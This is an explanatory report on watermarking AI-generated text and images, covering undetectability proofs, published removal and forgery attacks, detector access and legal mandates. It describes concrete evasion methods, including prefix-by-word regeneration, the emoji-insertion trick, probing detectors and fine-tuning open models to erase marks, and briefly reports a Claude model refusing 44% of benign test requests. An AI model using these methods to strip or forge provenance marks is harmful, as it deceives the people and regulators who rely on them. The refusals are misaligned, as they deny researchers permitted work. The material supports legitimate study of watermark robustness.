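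Their attacker also needs only an equally good answer, which may differ in meaning from the original. That is enough for a student, who can hand in any good essay on the set topic, but someone who wants to pass on a particular text has to preserve its meaning. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) uses this constraint by putting the mark in the meaning of the output instead of the exact words. It proves that the mark can survive changes that roughly preserve the meaning, as measured by a chosen piece of software. The guarantee requires that the model could have said several different things, and a propagandist who dictates the message in detail leaves it few options.

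*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It proves limits on how robust a watermark can be, even when attackers must keep the output the same length. The same limits hold when attackers can also add and delete words, because this gives them more options.

### Undetectable watermarks

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that a model can be watermarked without noticeably reducing the quality of its writing. Their watermark is undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, however many prompts they try. A noticeable drop in quality would let users tell the two apart. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

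Their software first lets the model write normally while it adds up the randomness in the word choices. A word that had a one-in-eight chance adds three bits. Once the total is high enough, the software combines the text so far with the key and uses the result to steer later choices. The same opening text is very unlikely to occur twice, so people without the key almost never see the same steering repeated and cannot find a pattern. Predictable answers never reach the required total, so the software leaves them unmarked.

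No design can avoid this gap. At most 2ᵗ responses to a given prompt can contain t or fewer bits of randomness. If t is 10, there are at most 1,024 such responses, and an outsider could ask the same question many times and notice if a watermark had changed how often each one appeared. An undetectable watermark therefore cannot cover short or predictable text.

The same paper proves that every undetectable watermark is removable if users can specify how the model's response begins. The attacker asks for a response and keeps only the first word. They then request a new response that begins with that word, keep the next word, and repeat this until the text is complete. Each word on its own must follow the unmarked model's probabilities, or an outsider could detect the watermark by repeating the request. The assembled text therefore contains no watermark.

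This attack is slow and expensive because the service must reprocess the growing text for every word. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token response would have cost $960 instead of 48 cents. A cheaper attack is to ask the model to put an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis, which breaks the sequences that many detectors rely on. But nobody has proved that adding the emojis doesn't change the quality of the writing.

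Later schemes are designed to combine these advantages. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme that resists editing and allows more varied output than an earlier one, and a separate theoretical scheme that is provably undetectable. The 2023 removal theorem covers every undetectable scheme, including the theoretical one.

### Published models and what the remover must not know

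The schemes above control how the software picks words, so the user of an open-weight model can switch them off. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) puts the mark in the model's parameters instead. The last layer of some language models has a number for each token, called a bias, that makes the token more or less likely. The developer adds a small random amount to every bias and keeps the list of amounts as the key. To check a text, the detector adds up the amounts for each distinct token in it, and a high total indicates the watermark.

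The researchers proved that removing this mark ruins the model if the remover does not know the original biases. Specifically, the proof assumes that the marked values are the remover's best guess at the originals, with errors equally likely in every direction. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 biases, so a random change to all of them hardly ever points back towards the original values. Removing the mark therefore requires a change larger than the one that added it by a factor of nearly the square root of the vocabulary size (about 220 here), though the theorem leaves out constant factors.

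The proof for text also assumes that the remover changes only these biases. The researchers argue informally that other changes to the model would not help, but they leave a proof of this to future work. Experiments are needed to determine whether such marks survive ordinary retraining.

A remover may well know the original biases. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no biases in the last layer, so an added set is easy to find, and deleting it restores the original model exactly. A remover can also restore the original if the developer has ever published an unmarked version. The theorem also assumes that the remover cannot train a good model of their own, because someone who could would be able to ignore the marked one. For the same reason, it offers no protection against someone who already has a different unmarked model that is good enough.

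The guarantee is also weak for short texts. For one setting of the mark's strength, the proof limits the chance of missing a marked text to e^(−0.0081T), where T is the number of different tokens. With 100 different tokens, the limit is 44%. Most responses in the researchers' experiments were about 300 tokens long and had fewer than 100 different tokens. The detector may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

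### Open and secret detectors

A public detector lets a teacher or journalist check a text without asking the company that made it. An attacker can also use it to learn which edits work. In the 1,000-word example with 62% green words, someone who knows the lists could bring z below 4 by changing 29 well-chosen words, if each change turns both that word and the next one red. Someone editing blindly would need to change about 240 words on average. Someone who knows the lists can also easily forge the mark by choosing green words, so that their own text looks like the model's work.

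Keeping the key secret but letting anyone submit texts to a detector is a compromise. An attacker can still test edits on the detector, as Murdoch did with Photoshop, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend watching for many near-identical queries. They also considered an attacker who tries to reconstruct the lists, which would take up to 2.5 billion tokens of queries if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each list depends on one preceding token. Making the lists depend on more preceding tokens soon makes reconstruction hopeless, but it also makes the watermark more fragile. If each list depends on five preceding tokens, changing one token scrambles the lists for the next five.

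Digital signatures can prevent people from forging a watermark, even if they can still remove it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) embed a signature in the text that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can create. Making the detector public therefore does not let others sign new text in the company's name, but people trying to remove the watermark can still use the detector to test their edits.

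For now, Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. Everyone else has to trust the company's statement that the watermark is there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check this without the key. He used a published test in which a model copies a string of digits, then chooses one of four words, such as names of fruit. If a watermark is present, the digits should affect the choice. The test detected the watermark in a small model that he had marked himself, but detected none in ten versions of the experiment on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

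One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the sequence just before it has already appeared. If Claude's software also counts sequences in the user's prompt, copying the digits would switch off the watermark in the part of the output being tested. Desyatirikov showed that this happens in a model he controlled, but could not tell whether it happens in Claude.

A redesigned test did find an effect in Fable that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. When Anthropic later marked the other two models, one showed a similar effect with no refusals. This suggests a watermark, although an unmarked model from another company had also produced an effect of that size. The better a watermark meets Christ, Gunn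 and Zamir's definition, the less such tests can find. Regulators who want to verify that text is marked will therefore need the key or access to a detector they trust.

### What "permanent" can mean in law

California requires hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible. If the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues hold for images, nobody can build a permanent watermark that also has few false positives, and a law that demanded one without exception would be impossible to obey. Whether a mark is "extraordinarily difficult" to remove depends on the money and effort required. Theorems can establish how many edits or requests an attack needs, but not how much money or effort a particular person is willing to spend.

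We also cannot predict mathematically how many people will try to remove a mark. A student who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not change a word, while a state propaganda office can assign staff to remove the mark. The theorem about Zhang and colleagues' attacker would hold whether one user in a million removed it or everyone did.

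## Experiments on removing and forging marks from hosted services

Zhang and colleagues proved that a patient attacker can remove a strong watermark, but their theorem doesn't show how long a real attack takes or how much it degrades the content. Researchers have measured both, mostly for pictures. They usually work as a hosted service's customer would, with access to marked output but not to the key or the model.

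### Ordinary handling and deliberate attack

Many marks disappear without a deliberate attack. A screenshot strips signed metadata, and text can lose its watermark when people mix it into other writing, according to Anthropic's help page on marking. If someone quotes two of Claude's sentences in a long email, there is probably too little marked text for a detector to find the watermark.

Image watermarks survive ordinary handling much better. In July 2026 SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes compression and geometric changes as attacks with limited effect.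 A deliberate attacker does better by choosing changes that damage the mark much more than the picture.

### The NeurIPS challenge

*Erasing the Invisible*, a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, offered $7,000 in prizes for removing hidden watermarks from images without harming their quality. The organisers' report, *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025), lists 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. Teams in the "beige-box" track knew which published methods had produced the watermarks but not the settings, while those in the "black-box" track knew nothing about the methods. On average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images.

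*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. After the team's attack, the detector still found the watermark in 13 of 300 images in the black-box track and 11 of 300 in the beige-box track. Knowing the watermarking method seems to have helped little, although the comparison is rough because the two tracks used different images.

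The team calls the loss of quality negligible, which slightly understates it. For one of the known watermarks, the first version of the team's removal method dulled the colours and contrast. Repairs raised the images' structural similarity score, on which 1 means identical, from 0.65 to 0.82, but also raised the share of watermarks still detected across the track from 2.3% to 3.7%. A person scrolling past would probably notice nothing wrong with the repaired images, though a close comparison with the originals might reveal differences.

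Contestants could submit up to five entries a day and see how many marks the detector still found, an advantage that a service can deny its customers. The two known watermarks were variants of academic schemes, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, so the results do not show how a commercial mark would have performed.

### UnMarker and the value of a closed detector

In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024) attacked watermarks without any feedback. They assumed an attacker who has only the marked picture, with no knowledge of the watermarking scheme and no unmarked pictures from the same provider. They reasoned that a watermark that survives cropping and compression must change how strongly a picture varies at different scales, from fine edges to broad areas of texture. Their software disturbs those variations where viewers are least likely to notice.

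Kassis and Hengartner tested their UnMarker attack on seven watermarking schemes, and the most resistant one still identified 43% of the treated pictures. Cao and colleagues dispute that the attack is universal, saying it is ineffective against watermarks placed in the random noise from which a generator builds a picture. Tree-Ring is a watermark of this kind, but Kassis and Hengartner report defeating it. Cropping may explain the disagreement, since *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that much of UnMarker's success against Tree-Ring comes from cropping the picture's edges.

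Accounts differ on how well UnMarker worked against SynthID. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* states only that the method worked more than half the time on several AI models, including Google's. United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* reports that SynthID's detection rate fell from 100% to about 21% after the attack.

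Kassis and Hengartner concluded that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes. A detection rate of 43% supports that conclusion only if attackers can check their results. An attacker who posted ten treated pictures without checking them would have less than one chance in 200 of getting all ten past the detector, if the outcomes were independent. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that attackers had no access to the detector, but this is out of date for images. Anyone can now ask Google's chatbot Gemini whether a picture contains SynthID, or upload it to OpenAI's public verification tool. An attacker can discard the pictures that are detected and, at the same detection rate, would need fewer than two attempts on average to get one that passes.

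### Faster attacks, and marks in video and sound

MarkNull, from August 2026, is far quicker. The attacker knows nothing about the watermark and has no access to a detector, but uses a public image generator as a stand-in for the provider's. Cao and colleagues tested it on nine image watermarks. After the attack, the detectors read 53% of the hidden bits correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The results were about the same for two research video watermarks, VideoShield and VideoMark.

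They also report complete success against SynthID, but they tested only 20 pictures and checked them by asking Gemini. An attack that worked 86% of the time would get a perfect score on 20 pictures about 5% of the time. Gemini's answers had also been unreliable. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) found that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat when the user uploaded others, so a tester who checked several pictures in one chat could have mistaken one success for many. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed this fault.

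| Test | What the attacker had | Computing | Result | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamshad and colleagues, unknown watermarks, 300 images | The images and up to five scored entries a day | Not given for this track | 4.3% of marks still detected | 0.136 on the contest's scale, where lower is better |
| Shamshad and colleagues, two known watermarks, 300 images | The same, plus the published methods | Under two hours' training on one professional graphics card, for one of the watermarks | 3.7% still detected | 0.153 on the same scale |
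| Kassis and Hengartner, seven image watermarks | Only the images | More than ten minutes per image, according to Cao and colleagues | At most 43% still detected | Less than earlier attacks, according to its makers; Cao and colleagues rate its fidelity medium |
| Cao and colleagues, nine image watermarks | The images and a public image generator | 0.5 seconds per image and about 6 GB of graphics memory, in the fast version | 53% of hidden bits read correctly, against 50% by guessing | Imperceptible, according to its makers |
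| Cao and colleagues, SynthID, 20 images | The same | The same | None detected by Gemini | High visual quality, according to its makers |

None of these tests covers audio. The SDMI contestants defeated four music watermarks in 2000, but a cloned voice in a scam call is a different target. An ordinary telephone line removes much of the sound, so it may destroy a watermark even if no one attacks it.

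### Text after paraphrase or translation

Anthropic concedes that people can get around Claude's text watermark "to some extent" by editing the text. It expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. The outcome depends on how many of the original word sequences survive.

Under the green-list scheme, a 1,000-word text with 62% green words had a z-score of 7.6, well above the detection threshold of 4. If a paraphrase keeps only a fifth of the original two-word sequences, and half of the new ones are green by chance, the share of green words falls to 52.4% and the score to 1.5. After the same paraphrasing, a text would have to be about 7,000 words long to be detectable. Paraphrasing should disrupt SynthID-Text, on which Claude's watermark is based, more easily, because each choice depends on the four preceding tokens instead of one.

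Translation removes even more of the watermark, since a French version contains none of the English word sequences. If Claude translates the text, it adds a new watermark, but another company's translator or an open-weight model will not add Claude's. Under the EU Code, marks should nevertheless survive translation into another language and back.

Some designers put the mark in the meaning of each sentence so that it can survive rewording. *SAMark* notes that paraphrasing a whole paragraph can still disrupt such marks by reordering the sentences, and proposes a scheme that does not depend on their order. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, prove that SynthID-Text's average score is vulnerable to extra tournament layers, and report an attack that "completely" breaks it without access to the system's workings. Because Anthropic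 keeps its settings secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's version shares the weakness.

Removing a text watermark by paraphrasing doesn't require any of this mathematics. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, called it "comparatively easy for a determined individual" to remove one. The main drawback is that paraphrasing may introduce errors, which matter more in a legal brief than in a fake product review.

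### False marks on genuine photographs

Forging a mark normally requires knowing more about it than removing it does, because a forger has to produce something the detector will accept, while someone removing a mark only has to damage it. But a detector that can recognise a mark after cropping and compression will also accept an imperfect imitation, so making a watermark more robust can make forgery easier.

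TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes an early demonstration by Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues, who added watermarks to pictures made by people, which made detectors flag them as AI-generated. In 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny published code that supposedly inserts Google's SynthID watermark into ordinary photographs and strips it from AI images. According to *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*, Google denies that the developer worked out how the system operates. The developer's own announcement and the denial from the company selling the product are both weak evidence, but an independent test on photographs of known origin could settle the matter.

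A forger may not need to imitate a mark, because a genuine one may show only that content passed through an AI system. If an AI image editor marks every picture it returns, someone can submit a real photograph, request a trivial change, and get back almost the same photograph with a valid signature and a watermark from the provider's own software.

Forging a mark on a real photograph could do serious damage now that a SynthID result can debunk a hoax. A politician photographed taking a bribe could circulate a marked copy of the picture and use the public detector to claim it was AI-generated. The photographer could answer with the original file, especially if the camera had signed it, but most photographs have no such signature. The low false positive rates in removal studies measure only how often a detector flags an unmarked picture by accident, so they don't show how well it resists deliberate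 forgery.

### Removal tools for Sora and Claude

Removal tools reach the public faster than the research does. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a moving logo on every video. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that half a dozen websites could remove it within minutes. The reporters tried three, and all worked.

That test concerned a visible logo. Erasing it does not necessarily affect an invisible watermark in the rest of the picture, or a fingerprint that the provider has stored. Google lets its customers remove the visible mark, but Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the SynthID watermark stays in the file when they do.

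The tools for removing Claude's watermark had a harder task, and there is far less evidence that they work. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Guillaume Meyer built the first version of his remover in about five hours. By 19 August, more than 14,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week. According to the Taiwanese news report *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識* (Lin, 2026), a rival called MarkScrub claimed 8,500 users after one day.

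The early versions probably removed nothing. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), such tools often concentrated on metadata and hidden characters, and Meyer admitted that the rewriting function his tool needed did not yet work. Claude's text watermark contains no hidden characters. Six days later, Stanciuc described Meyer's tool as rewriting the text but noted that it does not guarantee success. On 14 August Anthropic still described the watermark as a feature of future models, so some early users may have cleaned text that had never been marked.

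Because Anthropic limits access to its text detector, most customers of a removal tool also can't be sure whether it worked. Someone with a lot to lose from detection might reasonably rewrite the text by hand instead.

The AI Act does not forbid such tools. Lin quotes Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University, who finds no ban on making or sharing them in Anthropic's terms either. But using one to pass off Claude's work as a person's may break the company's rules against impersonating humans.

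### Do layers, new keys and extra effort deter people?

Developers do not promise a mark that nobody can remove. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" but a building block for better identification tools. The practical case for it is that several layers of marking, changes of key and the effort required will stop most people from removing the mark, even if experts succeed.

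Layered marks, such as the SynthID watermark and signed metadata that OpenAI now puts in its images, protect well against accidental removal. They help less against an attacker, who can easily delete the metadata and then has only the watermark to deal with. Two watermarks might be harder to remove than one, and *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes combining a fine-detail mark with a broad-texture one because UnMarker attacks the two in different ways. But *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a second watermark can remove the first. A fingerprint stored on the provider's server is more promising because an attacker can't delete it. The removal studies measured only whether a watermark remained, so they don't show how often an altered picture would still match its fingerprint.

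A new key helps against someone who has learned the old one, including a forger, but not against UnMarker or MarkNull, which never use the key. Frequent changes also cause more false alarms, because old pictures keep their old marks and the detector has to try every key. If each check wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000, a detector with ten keys will wrongly flag about ten in 1,000. The provider can make each check stricter to compensate, but the detector will then miss more damaged marks.

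The argument that removing watermarks takes too much effort has weakened the most. Treating 1,000 pictures with UnMarker would take about a week, at ten minutes each. MarkNull's fast version could treat them all in a little over eight minutes on a graphics card with about 6 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have. General-purpose image-editing models can also weaken watermarks. Once someone offers a working attack through a website, as happened with tools for removing the Sora logo, users only have to upload a file and click a button.

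Cao and colleagues suggest a different defence, a detector that recognises pictures altered by their own attack. This could make removing a mark suspicious in itself. But an altered picture did not necessarily come from an AI system, because anyone can run the same software on a holiday photograph.

Removal may still be uncommon even though it is easy. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reports that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with Google's tools by the spring of 2026, but no experiment shows what share of them have had the mark removed. GitHub stars and searches show only that people are curious about removal, and some presumably came from researchers, journalists or Claude subscribers annoyed by the announcement.

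In laboratory experiments, the attacker always tries to remove the mark. The McConnell hoax spread with its watermark intact more than two years after Kassis and Hengartner published their attack, which suggests that its maker didn't know, didn't care or didn't expect anyone to check. One case can't show how typical this is, and the sample is skewed because a hoax whose watermark had been removed would not have been reported as a success for SynthID.

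The experiments also leave out a faker's option of avoiding the hosted service. MarkNull needs a working copy of a public image generator, and anyone equipped to run MarkNull could use such a generator to make the picture without a hosted service's watermark. Attacking the hosted service's mark is worth the trouble only when the service's pictures are noticeably better.

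## Experiments on marks in open-weight models

Someone can avoid a hosted service's watermark by making a picture with an open-weight model. A provenance mandate can affect that person only if the developer puts a mark into the model's parameters and the mark survives other people's changes to the model. Researchers have been testing such marks since 2023, mostly on models that write text.

### The watermark that users could delete

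Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in August 2022, came with reference code (an example program for running the model) that added an invisible watermark. After the model generated a picture, a separate function hid the software's name in the pixels. The weights were not involved, so a user who deleted the line that called the function got the same picture without the watermark. Programmers who wrote their own software for the model could also leave the function out.

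A stronger watermark would not have helped, because users never had to attack it. Green lists and SynthID-Text have the same weakness because they also work outside the weights.

### Putting a mark into an image model

*The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a way to make an image generator produce pictures that are already marked. Stable Diffusion first generates a picture in compressed form, and the method changes only the decoder, the component that then turns it into pixels.

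The developer first trains two networks together. One hides a string of bits in pictures, and the other, the extractor, learns to read the bits even from altered copies. The developer then discards the first network, picks a fixed string as the signature, and retrains the image model's decoder until the extractor finds that string in every picture the decoder produces. The published model therefore has no separate marking step for a user to delete.

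To check a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many bits match the signature. Suppose the signature has 48 bits. An unrelated picture would match about 24 of them by chance, and would match 41 or more only about three times in ten million. So the result is still reliable if the extractor misreads several bits of a damaged picture.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that these marks withstand strong changes to the picture. However, a user can remove the mark from the generator itself, which is the subject of *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024). With Stable Diffusion, this takes no special technique, because the user can put back the original decoder, which has been public since 2022.

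### Putting a mark into a language model

For text, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested watermark distillation. The developer starts with a "teacher", an ordinary model whose software adds a watermark such as a green list. In the simpler version, the developer trains a second model, the "student", on a large amount of the teacher's marked text. In the other version, the developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word after the watermark has shifted them. Either way, the student comes to favour green words without any list in its software, and the teacher's detector works on the student's text.

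Student models learn the pattern imperfectly. In the same experiments, distillation gave a worse trade-off between quality and detectability than marking during generation, and the watermarks that distorted text least were the hardest to learn. *OpenMarkX* addresses this by training the model and the detector's pattern together, so that the detector tests for the pattern the model has learned.

Other methods change the weights directly. GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of them and keeps those numbers as the key. The detector calculates which changes to the weights would make a given text more likely, then checks whether those changes point in the same direction as the key. Larger random numbers make the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) improves this trade-off by training the model further with the detector's score as a reward, while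 keeping the model's output close to text written by humans or by a stronger model.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next word. The edit groups these summaries by meaning and raises the scores of a different set of green words for each group. A paraphrase mostly keeps the meaning, so it tends to keep the same green words. After another model paraphrased the marked text, the detector still caught 91% of passages from Llama 2 and 79% from Mistral, at a false positive rate of 1%.

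The detector compares the marked model with the unmarked original:

score = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

where T is the number of words or word parts and each p is the probability that one of the models gave to the word that actually appeared. A word with a probability of 12% in the marked model and 10% in the original adds about 0.18 to the sum. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote the text.

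This comparison works only if the developer keeps the original weights secret. Anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and undo the edit, so Bakshi and colleagues say the method does not suit models whose original weights are already public. They have released marked versions of four popular open models, but users can still avoid the mark by downloading the originals.

### What ordinary changes do to a text mark

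Users usually modify open-weight models. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) tests five text marks against the most common changes. The researchers marked a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, changed it, had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens, and counted how many the detector recognised at a false positive rate of 5%.

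Quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision so that a model fits on a smaller computer, did almost no damage to the marks. Even at four bits per parameter, four of the five marks remained detectable in at least 95% of passages, and the fifth had been weaker from the start. This is the most encouraging result for a mandate, because people who run models at home often use quantised versions. Pruning, which sets some of the parameters to zero, also did little damage.

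Fine-tuning, or training the model further on new text, weakened the marks much more. After 500 training steps on ordinary web pages, the detector recognised between 9% and 48% of passages, depending on the mark. The lower figure is close to the 5% of unmarked passages it would flag by mistake. The web pages contained no watermark, so the model learned to write without one, even though nobody had aimed the training at the mark or used the key. *OpenMarkX* supports this explanation, since detection collapsed after fine-tuning on raw text but held up after fine-tuning on marked text.

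Erasing the mark doesn't seem to make the writing worse. Gloaguen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another model. Lower scores suggest more fluent writing. For the distilled green-list mark, perplexity improved from 6.6 to 5.7 as detection fell from 99% to 35%.

They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and trains small added layers while leaving the original weights unchanged. This tests the provable scheme by Christ and colleagues, who argued only informally that changes outside the last layer's biases would not remove its mark. LoRA does not change those biases. Detection was still 94% after 500 steps but only 62% after 2,500, which counts against their argument.

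Further training also weakens OpenStamp. Its designers found that it lasted longer under LoRA than three earlier marks, although all of them faded. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) then tested it independently in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They kept the marked last layer fixed and trained the rest of the model for 500 steps on a total of about two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million English words, which is a tiny amount for training a language model. Detection fell from 95% to 29% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 12% for Mistral, and both models became slightly better at predicting the test text.

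The mark had not disappeared completely. A random passage from the fine-tuned Llama 2 still scored higher than a random passage from the unmarked model 97.5% of the time. But the passages were only 64 tokens long, and few reached a threshold strict enough to keep false positives below 1%. Longer texts would be easier to detect. A looser threshold would catch more marked passages, but it would also wrongly flag more people's writing.

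| Mark and model | Change | Detected before | Detected after | False positive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list, Llama 2 (Gloaguen and colleagues) | 4-bit quantisation | 99% | 98–99% | 5% |
| Distilled green list, Llama 2 (Gloaguen and colleagues) | 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| GaussMark, Llama 2 (Gloaguen and colleagues) | 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 99% | 48% | 5% |
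| OpenStamp, Llama 2 (Shekhar and colleagues) | 8-bit quantisation | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 (Shekhar and colleagues) | 500 steps of LoRA on web text | 95% | 29% | 1% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral (Shekhar and colleagues) | 500 steps of LoRA on web text | 85% | 12% | 1% |

A cruder attack on OpenStamp, wiping the model's last layer and training a new one, fails. When Bakshi and colleagues tried it, the model's perplexity was still 352 after 800 million tokens of training, compared with 15 for the marked model. Gently retraining the whole model is more effective and takes less compute.

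### Merging, distillation and longer training

Users also merge models by averaging their parameters, for instance to combine one good at German with one good at mathematics. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, merging the marked model in equal parts with the unmarked original cut detection of the distilled green-list mark from 99% to 50%. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

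They trained a mark to withstand merging. At each training step, they averaged the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions and adjusted the marked model so that the average would still write marked text. They then fine-tuned one copy for German and another for mathematics, and merged the two in equal proportions. The new training raised detection in the merged model from 22% to 70% on German text and from 8% to 53% on mathematics, at a false positive rate of 1%.

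The new mark hardly helped against fine-tuning alone. After fine-tuning for German, French or mathematics, detection of the standard mark fell from 96–99% to 14–52%, depending on the subject of the test, while detection of the new mark fell to 17–54%. Such fine-tuning is an ordinary way to improve a model, so a mandate that relied on these marks would lose many of them even if nobody tried to evade it.

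More training on marked text strengthens the mark but takes a great deal of computation. Gloaguen and colleagues marked GPT-2, a small, old model, using nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector recognised 57% or 63% of passages, depending on the training method, compared with 47% for the standard mark. *OpenMarkX* trains its model to resist the changes that erase the mark. Detection was still 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for earlier methods, all at a false positive rate of 5%.

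Training a new model on a marked model's answers is a poor way to escape the mark, because the new model picks up the same word preferences. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites research that detected the inherited pattern with less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of coincidence. That result concerns a model's output as a whole and doesn't show that a detector could recognise every short text.

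All these durability figures are for text. The evidence on image models is much more limited, although faked pictures and videos cause many of the harms that lawmakers want to prevent.

### Who uses open models to do harm

The best observational evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make such material, because offenders can run the models on their own computers without moderation.

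Members of the dark-web forums that IWF monitors warn each other against cloud services, fearing that the companies keep records and could identify them, and some forums ban people who use them. These offenders had already left hosted services for reasons unrelated to watermarks, so a marking rule for those services would not affect them.

IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, but also that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The figures therefore do not show how much of the increase came from open models.

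Other offenders use ready-made tools. *Harm without limits* describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls came forward as victims of "nudifying" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In South Korea, Telegram networks spread sexual deepfakes across more than 200 schools, universities and military units in 2024, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. A nudifying app may run on an open-weight model, but its operator controls the output much as a hosted service does, so a regulator who can find the operator can require a mark.

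A reliable mark would help the IWF's analysts decide whether there is a child still to be found, though it would not undo the harm to these victims. The analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. But they could not safely rely on a mark alone, since an abuser could forge it on a real photograph to make it look synthetic.

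The IWF's evidence covers one group of offenders with unusually strong reasons to hide. It does not show which tools fraudsters and political propagandists use, and many of them may prefer whichever tool is quickest.

Quality is one reason to stay with a hosted service. IWF cites an estimate that open models trail commercial cloud systems by several months, and experts who say the gap is narrowing. For many purposes, a lag of several months doesn't matter. Someone faking a photograph of a flooded hospital, for example, doesn't need the newest model to convince people who see it on a phone.

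No one can recall the unmarked models that people already have. Like copies of encryption code published in the 1990s, they keep working whatever the law later requires. A new rule would affect only new models, so it would become more effective slowly, as the old ones became outdated.

### Where a rule could still take hold

Developers are in the best position to mark a model, but only before release. Few have the money and computing power to train a leading model, and those that do can add a mark before anyone else has a copy. They can also keep the unmarked original secret, which methods such as OpenStamp require. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop people from changing them.

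Most people get open models from a few large hosting sites. Gloaguen and colleagues report that by early 2025, one of these sites, Hugging Face, held almost 200,000 modified models with more than 200 million downloads. A site could have each model generate 100 samples and run them through the original developer's detector. Testing the modified models alone would require about 20 million samples, a large but manageable job for a big company.

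It is harder to decide what to do with models whose marks fail. If a volunteer fine-tunes a marked model for German and the mark fades, the volunteer cannot restore it without the developer's help. A site that refused every such model would block much of the ordinary sharing that makes open weights useful. Under California's rule, hosting sites will face this problem with image, audio and video models from January 2027. Removing a model from a public site also does not stop people from exchanging it privately. IWF points out that LoRA add-ons are small files that work offline, and its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum in December 2025.

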